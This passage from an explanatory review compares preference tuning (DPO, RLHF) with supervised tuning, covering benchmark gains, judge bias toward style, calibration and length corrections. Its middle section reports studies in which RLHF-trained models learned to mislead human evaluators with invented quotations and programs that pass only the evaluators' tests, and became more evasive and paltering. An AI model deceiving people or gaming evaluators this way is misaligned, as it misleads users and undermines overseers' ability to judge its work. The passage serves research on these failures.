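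Even that benefit may not have needed preference pairs. Ganguly and colleagues replaced DPO with more supervised tuning, using the same amount of compute. On five harder benchmarks, the share of problems solved in all four attempts rose from 40.9% to 44.0%, compared with 43.9% for DPO. DPO was slightly more accurate per attempt (60.3% against 59.1%).

Gains like these depend partly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that DPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often substantially reduced performance, in some cases to below the supervised baseline. The best results frequently came from a rate of 10⁻⁷.

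### From checkable tasks to chat

Gains in maths and code are probably weak evidence about chat. In maths, developers can build preference pairs from answers they know to be right and wrong. For a question about coping with stress or choosing a laptop, they usually have only a judge's opinion, which mixes correctness with everything else the judge likes. Maths scores also depend only on the final answer, whereas a chat answer may contain a dozen claims that nobody checks. If DPO mostly makes a model more consistent, as it did in *Sequent-Prover*, it will help most where the model often already gets the right answer.

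Preference data can also teach habits that hurt performance on checkable tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, built 647 preference pairs about company filings and trained a supervised-tuned Qwen3.5-4B model on 549 of them. In 447 of the pairs, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of around 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shortened version without its numbers and dates. The other 200 pairs contrasted correct and incorrect tool calls. Training used a variant of DPO that averages over tokens, as SimPO does, and adds some supervised training on the preferred answers. Yuan fixed the analysis plan in advance and repeated the training with eight random seeds.

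Accuracy hardly changed at extracting a company's stock symbol, a section and a date from a passage (down 0.55 points). It fell by 3.5 points at writing tool calls and by 30 points at replying with only one of five category labels. The preferred answers had mostly been long analytical prose, which may explain why accuracy fell most on the label task, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

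The same experiment shows that automatic scoring can also treat a difference in style as one in substance. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to collapse to 61.6% under exact text matching because the models had started writing "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1". When Yuan counted the two as equivalent, accuracy was 98.8%.

### Approval without correctness

The clearest evidence that approval can rise without correctness improving comes from an experiment with human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared supervised models with versions trained further with PPO, so their results bear directly on preference tuning's gain over supervised tuning. They used two tasks with known answers.

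In the first task, a Llama-2-7B model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The team trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs. There were too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

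The team then recruited 35 people with experience of reading and question answering to judge answers, and 10 students who could program in Python to judge programs. They had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. They didn't know which model had produced the answer or program.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' accuracy | Wrong outputs approved |
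|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only cases in which both models were wrong, so it isn't affected by differences in how often each model was wrong. After RLHF, evaluators approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers to the reading questions. In one setting their overall accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

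Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Evaluators spent the full three minutes on the reading questions with both models, and slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs than on the baseline's. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the setting, so the decline wasn't due to a few gullible people. When the team trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. The models could therefore have learned to do better, but training with the usual kind of reward didn't produce that improvement.

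The changes went well beyond what people usually mean by style. In an argument about open-access journals, the RLHF model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The RLHF programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on running a few tests. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The supervised model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluators' first test. Correcting for length, lists and bold text would not remove most of the RLHF model's advantage with evaluators.

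The evaluators had only three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. Someone who had read all of it would probably have caught more of the invented evidence. The researchers also point out that the public votes behind many rankings often come from people who spend about a minute. The result probably applies more to quick judgments of hard questions than to questions whose answers the user can easily check. Both models were small and weak by today's standards, so bluffing may have raised their ratings more than it would a stronger model's.

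*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern, although it measured misleading language rather than wrong answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase from the baseline. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" rose by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1% and unverified claims by 4.2%. Paltering, or misleading people with literally true statements, rose by 4.1%. This supports the idea that approval can rise while honesty falls, but it doesn't replicate the finding about correctness.

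### Judge scores and measured abilities

Model judges allow the comparison to cover many more tasks. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) combined 19 existing benchmarks, with more than 150,000 questions that have known answers, into scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then took Llama-3-8B models that had been supervised on three different datasets and compared each one before and after DPO on preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

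| Supervised dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard (judge's score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's scores rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two. World knowledge fell by one to two points in all three, more than the half-point margin of error. Instruction following changed by no more than two points, within its margin of error of about 3.5. Safety improved clearly only for the Magpie model.

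So the judge rewarded something these benchmarks hardly measure. That could be style, but Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical requests, and a model might get better at explaining code without learning new facts or following formatting rules more closely. The loss of knowledge isn't universal either. The Olmo 3 models, which were trained on different preference data, kept their MMLU scores after DPO and gained 4 points on PopQA. Feuer and colleagues used only one set of preference pairs, and ORPO did better than DPO in their experiment.

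To see what influenced the judge's verdicts, they asked it to score style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately, along with an overall score. Across the models they tested, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. They conclude that judges give style the most weight. The correlations alone don't establish that, because the same judge gave all the scores and may have scored style higher in answers it rated highly overall.

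A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers. The team altered the Magpie model's post-DPO answers in one way at a time, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. Changing one important fact by hand in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the wording bland and repetitive lowered it by 8%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and making the tone obnoxious and sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

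Some of those penalties are fair. Few people want sarcasm from an assistant, and extreme compression can make an answer hard to follow even if it keeps every claim. One changed fact may also be a small part of a long answer. But an important error in every answer drew a far smaller penalty than brevity did, which suggests that a model could lose a fair amount of accuracy and still gain in win rate if its answers became fuller.

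### Confidence after supervised tuning and after DPO

A model can also seem more reliable than it is by being too sure of itself. Supervised tuning should discourage this. Suppose 70% of questions of a certain kind have the answer "yes" and the model can't tell them apart any further. If p is the probability it gives to "yes", its average training loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, so the best strategy is to be exactly as confident as the data warrant.

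DPO can make a model more confident than its training data justify. If "yes" is the preferred answer in 70% of the pairs and "no" in the rest, the loss is lowest when β times the change in the log-odds of "yes" equals ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 0.05, that means the log-odds rise by about 17. A model that started out undecided would end up almost certain of "yes", although it would still be wrong 30% of the time. Real training usually stops well before that point, but it moves the model in that direction.

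Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a β of 0.05 for DPO. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen label. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes".

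The table shows averages over seven tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Accuracy | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
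| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised tuning gave the highest accuracy and by far the best calibration. DPO lowered the model's calibration error but made its confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so Xie and colleagues' claim that DPO made confidence less reliable is only half right. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was badly overconfident, so the experiment mostly shows that supervised tuning can correct this overconfidence and that DPO corrects much less of it.

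The preference pairs also put DPO at a disadvantage. The rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong label for multiple-choice tasks and an empty string for maths and trivia. A pair with an empty rejected answer teaches the model to write something rather than nothing, but very little about which answers are right. On the maths problems, discrimination fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Pairs of plausible right and wrong solutions might well have worked better.

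These measurements are of the model's internal probabilities, which readers of its answers don't see. A model can assign nearly all its probability to one label and still write "perhaps". The measurements are a reason to expect more assertive wording after preference tuning, but they don't show that judges will see it in the answers.

### When correcting for length moves the problem

In their length-penalty experiment, Lamparth and colleagues measured confidence using the model's own stated probability that each of its trivia answers was right. They ran three training conditions four times each and saw the effect grow with the penalty.

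| Condition | Answer length (tokens) | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | Calibration error | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 0.81 | 56% | 0.26 | 60% |
| No penalty | 204 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Moderate penalty | 188 | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 61% |
| Strong penalty | 170 | 0.84 | 41% | 0.41 | 62% |

The model did worse when it had to produce an answer itself and was slightly surer of the answers it gave, but its MMLU accuracy held steady, so it hadn't become less capable across the board. The 41% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, but the top of that range is still just below the 53% to 58% interval for training without a penalty. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned an answer when challenged, showed no clear trend.

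Confidence and accuracy held steady without a penalty, which is reassuring about preference tuning itself, at least for this short run on one small model. Lamparth and colleagues blame the penalty for discouraging hedges, which add length and which reward models tend to score lower anyway. They didn't check whether the reward model's scores had come to depend more on confidence, so this part of the explanation is still a guess.

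They also prove that a common way of testing such corrections can't detect the problem. Developers often use an audit set, a fixed collection of answers, to check that a corrected reward model's scores no longer rise with length and that it still picks the better answer. But training changes which answers the language model writes, and the effect depends on which features go together in that model's own answers.

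The core of the proof is short. Suppose the reward is the sum of three features (length, confidence and true quality) and that the features vary in the starting model's answers according to a normal distribution. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. If the developer removes length from the reward, the averages change by

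change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence)/β

change in quality = −Cov(length, quality)/β

If the starting model's longer answers hedge more, the first covariance is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the trained model more confident. If its longer answers are also better, quality falls. With another starting model, the same correction could leave confidence unchanged and raise quality. An audit set made from other answers measures neither covariance. The proof constructs four starting models for which every possible audit score is identical, even with perfect knowledge of true quality. Yet the correction succeeds cleanly with one, succeeds but shifts confidence with another, and does harm with the other two.

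Developers can tell these outcomes apart by training models with and without the correction and comparing their answers on quality and other features as well as length. The proof also doesn't apply in the same way if the audit set consists of the starting model's own answers, because a developer can then estimate the covariances.

An audit can look good while accuracy falls. In another of the paper's experiments, the team applied a published correction that subtracts the average effect of length from the reward. Across five reward models, this cut the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But using the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 solutions to each grade-school maths problem lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% for one model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, and changed it by less than one point in either direction for the other four.

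Of the 30 published bias corrections in their survey, Lamparth and colleagues classify five as lowering true quality in at least one setting, two of them based on re-tests they ran themselves. Twelve others were reported to improve the models trained with them, but without results for the features they didn't target. The quality of a trained model's answers was never measured for the remaining 13, and confidence after training wasn't measured for any of the 30. Measuring all of this is a demanding standard, and the gaps don't show that a correction moved the bias somewhere else, only that such a shift would have gone unnoticed.

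Length-controlled AlpacaEval avoids the first problem because it scores the answers that a trained model writes, but it doesn't report how the confidence of their wording has changed. If the judge favors confident wording, as many model judges and reward models do, the regression's strength term will include the gain from a model's more assertive wording. For example, if assertive wording adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning and the two models are otherwise equal, the length-controlled win rate would be 57%, even though the answers don't differ in length or correctness.

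Adding a confidence term to the regression would remove the credit a model gets for sounding sure, but it would also penalise a model that sounds sure because it is right. A fair adjustment would discount only the confidence that a model's accuracy doesn't justify, which requires knowing which answers are correct.
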